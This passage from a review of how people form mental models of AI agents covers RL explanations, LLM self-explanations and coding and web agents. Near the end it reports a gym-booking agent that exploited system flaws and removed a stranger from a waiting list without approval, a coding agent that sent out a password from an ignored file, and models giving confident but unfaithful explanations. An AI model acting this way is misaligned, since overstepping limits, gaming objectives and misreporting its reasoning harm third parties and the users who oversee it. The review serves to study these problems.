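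At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They gave up to 10 extra points for subtler observations and deducted up to 15 for mistakes. Someone who wrote that the tank always attacks enemies to get the highest score, but also tries to keep itself alive, would earn 75 points for the first three ideas and lose 15 for the mistake about survival.

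### Explanations improved descriptions

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, although scores varied widely within each group. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement, but with only about 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate one.

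Reward bars seem to have helped people understand what the agent was trying to do. Of the 46 people who wrote that it maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the researchers had told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, so some people may have earned the 25 points for this answer by repeating what they had heard.

A better test is whether people noticed a flaw in the agent. During training, it sometimes acted at random and attacked its friends, so its reward estimates included the resulting penalties. It stopped acting at random after training, but the estimates didn't change, so they still predicted that it would lose points this way if it lived too long. M_A was therefore wrong about the agent's own future behaviour. Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated future penalties, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Saliency maps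 may have helped people notice that the tank became reckless when it was about to die, since ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

### Predictions improved only for some moves

Each of the four groups, including the one with no explanations, made the most accurate predictions for several decisions. No group became more accurate over the session.

Reward bars helped most when there was an enemy tank on the map. At the fourth decision, one was threatening a friendly city. Many people expected the agent to defend the city, but it attacked a different enemy, and 77% of participants predicted wrongly. None of the agent's six reward types was for attacking tanks. Of the 19 people who predicted correctly, 13 had seen the reward bars. One participant who had not seen them explained that "before attacking you need to save your territory first." This reasoning is an example of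 what Premack and Woodruff called empathy.

At three other decisions, people who had seen both explanations were the least accurate, and those who had seen neither were the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant who had seen no explanations predicted this by assuming the agent would pick the weakest enemy. Another, who had seen both, considered the tank's own health, which objects were enemies, and a preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target.

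This decision also shows a weakness in the scoring. Writing that the agent prefers healthier enemies was worth 12.5 points, while writing that it focuses on weak targets lost a participant 5, even though the second rule gave the right prediction here. Both rules are rough summaries of what the agent does, so a person can score well for her description and still predict particular moves badly.

At two decisions, no group predicted the agent's move more accurately than the 25% expected from guessing. Both times, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies.

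The explanations also changed what people paid attention to. Over the 14 decisions, participants who saw only reward bars tried to predict the agent's next explanation about 3.5 times on average, compared with once for those who saw only saliency maps. The reward-bar group also referred to the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 for people with no explanations. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the reward-bar group may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars.

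Nobody improved, even though participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, which pilots monitoring an autopilot rarely do. But there were only 14 decisions, and the situations differed so much in difficulty that some learning could have gone unnoticed. Anderson and colleagues also discuss a study with a better result. Madumal and colleagues asked 120 people online to predict the actions of an agent playing StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and found that their explanations worked significantly better than the alternatives they tested. However, participants chose from a short list of possible actions, which may have made the task easier.

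### The effort of using explanations

People who saw reward bars rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps. At every decision, the extra time people took with both explanations was greater than the sum of the extra time taken with bars alone and with maps alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, lists 17 cases in which people with both explanations ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

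The comparison is not quite fair, because people with both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with only the maps had one. The first group may have spent some of their extra time on the additional maps.

At four of the decisions, at least 75% of people who saw no explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

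### Learning what a partner can do

In a cooperative game, a player also needs to know what the agent is capable of. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues studied such a game in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*. A person guesses the word an AI agent has in mind from one-word clues. Some people played while thinking aloud, and a larger group played online and then answered questions about the agent. Those who won more often also estimated its abilities more accurately.

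This may be because knowing which associations an agent is likely to make helps a player interpret its clues. But the result is a correlation, so winning could also have taught people more about the agent, or good players could be better at judging their partners.

What people learn first may also have too much influence on what they believe later, a tendency called anchoring bias. Nourani and colleagues (2021), cited by Sanchez and colleagues, reported that it affects both people's mental models of AI systems and how much they rely on them. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference if the system stays the same. Someone who sees ten successes and then five failures should end up with the same opinion as someone who sees the failures first. A person with anchoring bias will think better of the system if the successes came first.

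Explanations do not necessarily undo an early mental model. Anderson and colleagues describe a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues of how office workers understood a system that predicted when their managers could be interrupted. Explanations corrected some misconceptions, but the overall structure of the workers' mental models stayed the same. Kempton had made a similar observation about the valve theory of the thermostat.

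### When a more accurate system makes the team worse

If a system changes, recent evidence about it should count for more than old evidence. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when an update changes the mistakes people have learned to expect from a system. In its example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions than before.

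To test the idea, the researchers paid people online to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Marvin said whether each object on an assembly line was defective, and the player could accept the answer or choose "compute", which always gave the correct one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. Defects were assigned at random, so players could not learn to spot them and could only learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

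Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents). Suppose Marvin is wrong about exactly the blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. A player who has learned this will compute the blue squares and accept the other 80 answers, earning $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

| Objects Marvin gets wrong | What the player computes | Earnings per 100 objects |
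|---|---|---|
| 20 blue squares (before the update) | Blue squares | $3.20 |
| 15 small blue squares | Blue squares, as before | $3.20 |
| 15 small blue squares | Only small blue squares | $3.40 |
| 15 red circles | Blue squares, as before | $0.20 |
| 15 red circles | Only red circles | $3.40 |

If Marvin's remaining errors are all on small blue squares, the player's old rule is still safe, and she can earn slightly more by refining it. If Marvin is now wrong about red circles instead, she accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, earning $2.60 and losing $2.40. She therefore earns almost nothing until she notices the change, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

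Players in the experiment saw 150 objects, and the update came halfway through. An update that introduced no new errors improved the team's results, while an equally accurate one that introduced new errors left the team worse off than no update would have.

The payments made it hard for players to benefit from a change in Marvin's errors. In the example, the player loses an average of 3 cents per object while she uses the outdated rule and gains only 0.2 cents per object once she has learned the new one. To come out ahead over the remaining 75 objects, she would have to learn the new rule within the first four. Over thousands of objects, the more accurate version would leave her ahead even if she learned slowly. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty to imitate medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

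To find out whether ordinary retraining creates new errors, they trained systems that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For each pair of systems they calculated a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example with the red circles, this is 65/80, or 0.81. The real systems scored between 0.40 and 0.76, although the later versions performed better overall. Developers can reduce the problem by retraining with an added penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this could often make an update more compatible with little loss of performance, but that a very compatible update could be noticeably less accurate.

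Marvin only labels objects and doesn't plan, but updating a learned planner could cause the same problem. A person who has learned when to step in may be worse off after an update, even if the new version requires intervention less often.

### Available, compact and aligned

People's difficulty with the tank might suggest that they cannot predict complex algorithms. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, argue that how an algorithm works inside matters much less than whether its behaviour matches an idea people already have. They propose three conditions:

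- An algorithm is available if the idea behind it readily comes to mind when people see what it does.
- It is compact if people can think of its behaviour as a single idea.
- It is aligned if people who apply that idea get the same answers as the algorithm.

They claim that people can predict an algorithm accurately if it meets all three conditions, and only then.

The experiment tested this with 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each person studied a feed ranked in one of these ways, without any description of the rule. They then predicted which post in each of 40 new pairs the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback on ten pairs and none on the other 30.

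Five of the rules met all three conditions. Two were simple rules that ranked posts by number of likes or by date. The other three used AI models to rate toxicity, writing quality or how factual a post sounded. The remaining 20 rules each failed at least one condition. Ranking by the share of punctuation marks that are commas is compact and exact, but hardly anyone thinks of it. One rule that wasn't compact put well-written posts first if they had many likes and badly written posts first if they had few. Ranking by likes with random errors added is easy to think of but not aligned.

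People predicted the five rules correctly 85% of the time and the others 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even the least predictable of the five scored 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the others. People could therefore predict a neural network's toxicity ratings much better than they could predict a simple count of commas.

Most people's difficulty was finding the rule. Those who described it perfectly predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, but only 133 of the 1,250 described it correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five predictable rules. When people couldn't find the real rule, they usually fell back on familiar ideas. Among those whose rule had nothing to do with likes, views or other engagement, 44% thought it did. Some added more features when their predictions failed, but rarely worked out how the features combined, which made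 their theories hard to disprove.

A few people predicted well with the wrong rule. One woman put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the formula that ranked her feed used likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked only because of a coincidence in the posts, so it could fail on a different set.

The alignment condition is nearly circular, since anyone who has the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly by definition. The more informative finding is that people rarely discover an exact, simple rule like counting commas, even after ten rounds of feedback.

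The experiment also tested mostly clear cases. The researchers had classed a ranking by likes divided by views as not compact, but in an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted it better than the theory allowed. Many had used other rules that happened to give similar answers, and accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which those rules gave different answers. The main experiment left this ranking out, partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case. It is therefore still unclear how complicated a rule can be before people can no longer follow it.

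### Earlier failures in these terms

The three conditions help explain why prediction fails in several other cases. The valve theory is available and compact, but not aligned with how the furnace works. The autothrottle rule is compact and exact, but not available to most pilots. Adaptive cruise control is available and compact, but it is not aligned with drivers' predictions when the radar loses a car they can still see.

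The tank's choices were not compact, because they depended on the sum of six estimates for each of four attacks. Reward bars showed people all 24 estimates but left them to do the adding, which may be why the bars helped people describe the agent but did not improve their predictions overall.

The theory doesn't fully cover Marvin. Popowski and colleagues used algorithms that never changed, and they note that predicting a system's errors may require knowing how it works inside. Their experiment also involved ranking posts rather than choosing a series of actions to reach a goal.

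It is also easy to decide which condition an algorithm didn't meet after people have failed to predict it. A stronger test would rate the algorithm on each condition before people try to predict it. For availability, Popowski and colleagues suggest showing people what an algorithm does and asking them to list the rules it might be using. A carmaker could show drivers a car that speeds up on a bend and ask them for possible reasons. If hardly anyone mentions the radar losing the vehicle ahead, the carmaker should expect drivers to be surprised when it happens.

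## Language models: how people generalise from a few answers

One language model can translate a letter, solve an equation and plan a holiday, so nobody can test it on everything before relying on it. People have to guess what else it can do from the few answers they have seen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a model's answers. They call this pattern the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. For a planner, this would be the part of M_H (the human's model of the agent) that covers what the agent can do.

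### Revising a belief after one answer

In their survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. The researchers did not name any model, so the estimates show what people expect of language models in general.

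Most randomly paired questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change them, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples. When given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, from a separate set of 492 pairs, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the earlier answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways.

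BERT's predictions suggest that people change their expectations of a model more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For example, if a model correctly answers an easy question about colours, people hardly change their expectations of how it will answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to change them if it gets the easy question wrong.

These inferences can fail even when two questions look almost the same. In one puzzle, members of a football team swap positions. People who saw a correct answer about Claire's final position became more confident that the model could also answer correctly about Alice's, but Llama-2 70B answered only the question about Claire correctly.

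### Why a more capable model can score worse

Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She realises that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she asks it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes the second model can do all three types, so she asks it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the less capable model.

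To score how well a model fits people's expectations, the researchers used

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. They averaged this over 500 sampled pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible average, so that a perfect fit scores 1. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 she needs to be 50% sure, and with α = 99 she needs to be 99% sure.

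| Model | Score if the user needs to be 50% sure | Score if she needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can make people overconfident.

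The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With α = 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. The table therefore implies that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions and Alpaca about 61%, and BERT estimated these beliefs. Dividing by the highest possible average also removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 got 30 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, and people relied on each model as often as they expected it to be right, they would accept about 19 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 36 from Alpaca. The result does show that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model.

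### What is hard for people

People may generalise this way because they judge a model as they would judge a person. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. One failure on a hard problem should lower the teacher's belief that the pupil is strong from 50% to 33%, while one failure on an easy problem should lower it to 5%. Treating the two failures differently is sensible for pupils, but if a model's mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, both should count the same.

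Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. They gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, and ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's performance, and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, though the decline was about half as steep as the one they expected for a person. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

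A second experiment tested whether experience corrects this. Participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard tasks, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use humans for easy tasks and the AI for hard ones. But someone who thinks that whoever is better at hard tasks must also be better at easy ones will use the AI for everything.

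At the end, 34% of participants did so when the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, and the experiment cannot show which change in presentation mattered.

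More than half of the participants still found the best policy with the human-like AI, so people can learn from feedback despite projecting. Using the AI for all of the final 20 tasks, half of them easy, was also only a small mistake. It would solve 13.2 tasks on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 with humans alone.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

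Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They collected real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, and paired answers that parents had rated equally useless. One answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is no help, but it is less strange than a recommendation of baby food.

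About 450 parents or expectant parents saw the more reasonable mistakes made by the chatbot Dewey, and about as many saw the stranger ones. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the second. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) went on to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stranger mistakes deserved no extra weight because most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but participants couldn't have known that because they saw only failures.

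Raux suggested in an interview (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*) that developers could train chatbots to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most. This would keep people from abandoning a good system over one odd answer, but could also make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

### Tests with newer models

Current models get far more of these questions right than ChatGPT 3.5 or Llama-2 did, so the accuracy figures above are out of date, but people may still judge AI by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This error is about the system's preferences, which are closer to a planner's goal and costs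 than to its abilities.

Vafa and colleagues showed people only one answer before asking for a new estimate. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people saw ten AI answers in each of three areas: grammar, travel and questions about images. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. They had also predicted how one right or wrong answer would change their belief, so researchers can compare the predicted changes with the actual ones.

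### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A language model can also explain its answers, which might help people predict the next one. In model reconciliation, the search robot's explanations came from the map it planned with. A language model instead generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, and the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

In one example from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

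An explanation can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do. Researchers test this by measuring counterfactual simulatability. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The predictor does this with and without the explanation, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

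One of Karvonen and colleagues' items involves a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max at 10 and min at 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

If the programmer renames max and min to a and b, a predictor who thinks Gemma is bad at arithmetic will expect the same mistake, but one who has read that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake will expect it to disappear. With the new names, it disappeared in 29 of 30 responses. A different model found this explanation by editing the prompt in various ways and measuring how often the mistake occurred.

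If predictors are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

The explanation has therefore removed a quarter of the errors.

### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

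*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reported a test in which 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of 5%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may have come from considering the questions a second time, but if the explanations caused it, they made people much more confident while barely improving their predictions.

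The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. When a follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people often remained unsure. A persuasive detail could also mislead them. From an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

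### Why models gain more than people

Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. The stronger one gained about 15 points from explanations and the weaker one about 31. These models first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so some of the gain may have come from attempting more questions. On the items that people also judged, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would match half the time. The models' gains are therefore weak evidence of how much the explanations would help a person.

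*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem, which is that language models can guess many of a classifier's errors without help. The models had to predict the output of text classifiers, for example whether a classifier would label a film review positive. The classifiers had labelled only half the test items correctly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored over 70% without seeing any explanation or any of the classifier's earlier outputs, so they must have matched more than 40% of its errors.

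The predictors seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves, and explanations changed few of their predictions. A person might make different errors from the classifier and so have more to learn from an explanation, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a model's scores to approximate how useful explanations are to humans, a practice still current in November 2026.

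### When explanations help and when they mislead

Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations consistently helped when the predictor was also a model. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short descriptions of people. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the predictor predicts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

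Most of this benefit did not depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

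The type of explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several types using questions about short passages of text. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three models, and the table gives the range of gains across those models.

| What the predictor received | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
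| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning showed no such advantage in their January study. The results probably differ because both questions in the June test were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could help the predictor answer the other. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded.

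To check how much of the gain came from such information, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that helped predict any of the models.

Karvonen and colleagues set a harder test in August 2026, using unexpected behaviours. Many came from real conversations, which were often long and contained several possible causes. They trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using thousands of explanations from experiments like the one with randomNum. Five other models then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change the behaviour.

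Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of the predictors. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

The same explanations can help one predictor and hurt another. Suppose they point to the right prediction 65% of the time. A predictor that is right 55% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points by always following them, but one that is right 80% of the time loses 15. The stronger predictor would benefit only if it could tell which explanations to ignore.

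Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne's because the tasks differed. If a model explains that it judged one patient mainly by age, a predictor can apply that directly to the next patient. In a long conversation, an explanation may be partly right but not cover the edit in question.

The August study used only models as predictors, so it is unclear whether such explanations would help or mislead people. People who find a long conversation hard to follow might benefit, as the weaker models did. But the volunteers in January became much more confident after reading explanations that hardly improved their accuracy, so people may also struggle to recognise a wrong explanation when it is specific and sounds certain.

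## Coding and web agents: delegating work to a system that chooses its own steps

A language model's wrong explanation can do more harm when the model has acted before giving it. Developers can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools for editing files, running commands and operating a web browser. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the steps and then reports what it did. The agent is a planner, but it is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan, and nobody has listed its goal, costs and information.

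Users of coding agents see only part of the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains records of almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, with 229,000 user requests and 2 million agent actions, or roughly nine actions per request. More than 45% of the actions were operating system commands, which can do far more than edit code. *HCAI Agentic Systems* gives further reasons why it is hard to tell users what such systems can do. The range of tasks keeps changing, and results depend on the wording of the request and partly on chance.

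### A file it could read and a booking it could cancel

In the example from Sanchez and colleagues, the programmer who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore is wrong about the agent's actions. Programmers often list files containing passwords there. Suppose the agent opens one of these files while investigating a failed database connection. It sends the password to the company that runs the language model, then repairs the connection. The programmer is pleased and nothing has surprised her, so she has no reason to revise her mental model.

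The other case, which became public in August 2026, involved an Australian man whose agent booked his gym classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes well beyond the normal limit. When the man asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list. He had not approved the removal, and according to ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, the agent could not undo it.

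He may have been wrong about the agent's actions, because an ordinary customer should not be able to cancel someone else's place. Or he may have been wrong about its costs, if he assumed that it would avoid harming a stranger as a considerate friend would. Nobody can tell which without knowing what he had in mind. ASD classes the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with the user's intent. Waiting for someone to drop out might take days and cancelling a booking takes seconds, so a planner that counts only time will cancel the booking if it can.

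If he knew how the agent had made the earlier reservations, they were a clue to what it might do next, because an agent that has used one flaw to get around a limit is more likely to use another.

### Search engines and teams

People often apply their mental model of an older system to a new one. In 2025, Brachman and colleagues had 24 employees of a large technology company look for information with an agentic chatbot, then studied how they thought it worked and judged its answers. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 17 participants talked about search and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models.

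The search model is partly right, since the chatbot did look things up. But unlike a search engine, which shows pages people wrote, a language model writes a new answer that may not match its sources. Many participants judged answers by simple features such as length, and they were often very confident in wrong answers. Of the 16 who wanted more detail about the system's logic, only 11 opened the details available. The participants worked at a technology company, so the general public may well know less.

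People who use several agents at once, by contrast, think of them as a team whose members have roles, such as assistant or reviewer. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) found this in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, for which they interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who were building or using multi-agent tools. The developers walked through their tools and described past work with them. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops.

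The team model can make a reviewing agent seem more useful than it is. Suppose one agent writes code with a serious error in 20% of tasks, and a second agent misses 20% of those errors. Only 4% of tasks then end with an undetected error. But if both agents use the same language model, the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the writer. If it misses half of the errors for this reason, the figure rises to 10%. Human colleagues also share blind spots, but two agents may be copies of one model with different instructions. Naik and colleagues did not test whether developers overestimate reviewing agents in this way. All 13 of their participants came from Microsoft, so other users may think of these tools differently.

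### How people brief an agent

The instructions people write for an agent also suggest what they expect it to do. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to imagine handing over a project that would take a few months. Each had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI, in an order that varied between participants. The team told participants that the AI was competent and could write and run code, search the internet and write documents. It interviewed them afterwards about the differences between their two briefs.

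In the study by Petridis and colleagues, participants' briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for a human colleague averaged 175. For the colleague, participants mostly described the purpose of the project and left room to explore. For the AI, all 16 specified the outputs in detail, and half listed the sources it should use. Several required the AI to stop and check in, because they expected it to "steamroll right ahead" when it should ask a question.

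Participants also expected the AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise the project needed something simple. In planning terms, he thought the agent's cost function would omit maintenance unless he specified it.

The participants all had long experience with AI tools, but nobody ran the briefs. The study therefore recorded their beliefs about AI without testing whether they were right or whether the extra 171 words would have helped. Some of these beliefs may also be out of date, since the models participants had in mind included Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

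Programmers often save such instructions in a file that the agent reads before every task. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 of these files, containing about 1,300 rules, from one global technology company. They classified the rules in 15 files by hand and used a language model for the rest. The rules covered 15 kinds of behaviour under four broad expectations: follow the company's standards, write reliable code, solve problems effectively and work well with the user. Some rules require the agent to run tests before finishing, leave unrelated code alone or ask for help when stuck.

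It is hard to tell from these rules what programmers expect an agent to do. A programmer who writes that the agent must make sure a test builds wants it to do this, but she may have added the rule because she expects the agent to skip that step. Chakraborti and colleagues raised the same problem about robots, where people's labels for a plan could reflect what they wanted the robot to do or what they expected it to do.

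Detailed rules are also limited because people can forbid only the actions they have thought of. The man at the gym would have had to suspect that his agent could cancel other people's bookings before he could tell it not to. A more general rule, such as asking before doing anything that affects someone else, would have covered the case even though he didn't know about the flaw, provided the agent followed the rule.

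### How often people step in

In practice, users in the SWE-chat records interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which fits the belief of Petridis's participants that an AI seldom pauses unless told to. These three figures cover only Claude Code, the most common agent in the records, and a language model classified the users' responses.

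The 45.7% is not the share of turns in which the agent surprised someone, because a programmer may ask for a rough version and expect to correct it. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the details. Most sessions also went fairly well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success, again according to a language model. The figure also misses errors that nobody notices, so a programmer who doesn't know that her password has left her computer would count as satisfied.

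Half of the turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, which leaves users little time to interrupt. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and few people will watch closely for that long, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. People corrected the agent about as often when it wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing, so those who delegate the most do not simply accept whatever it produces. However, the programmers had chosen to publish these sessions, and they may be more careful or more enthusiastic than most.

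### Understanding code that someone else wrote

To check an agent's work, a programmer needs to understand the code it has changed. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether using an agent makes this harder. They randomly assigned computer science students either an agent or a chatbot, both running GPT-4.1, and analysed results from 54 students. The agent edited the student's files, showing each change for the student to accept or reject. The chatbot gave only short, general examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

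The students had up to 50 minutes to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. They then answered 12 unexpected questions about their own code. Some questions were about which pieces of code were in their files, and others were about what a piece was for or how the website would change if someone altered it. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

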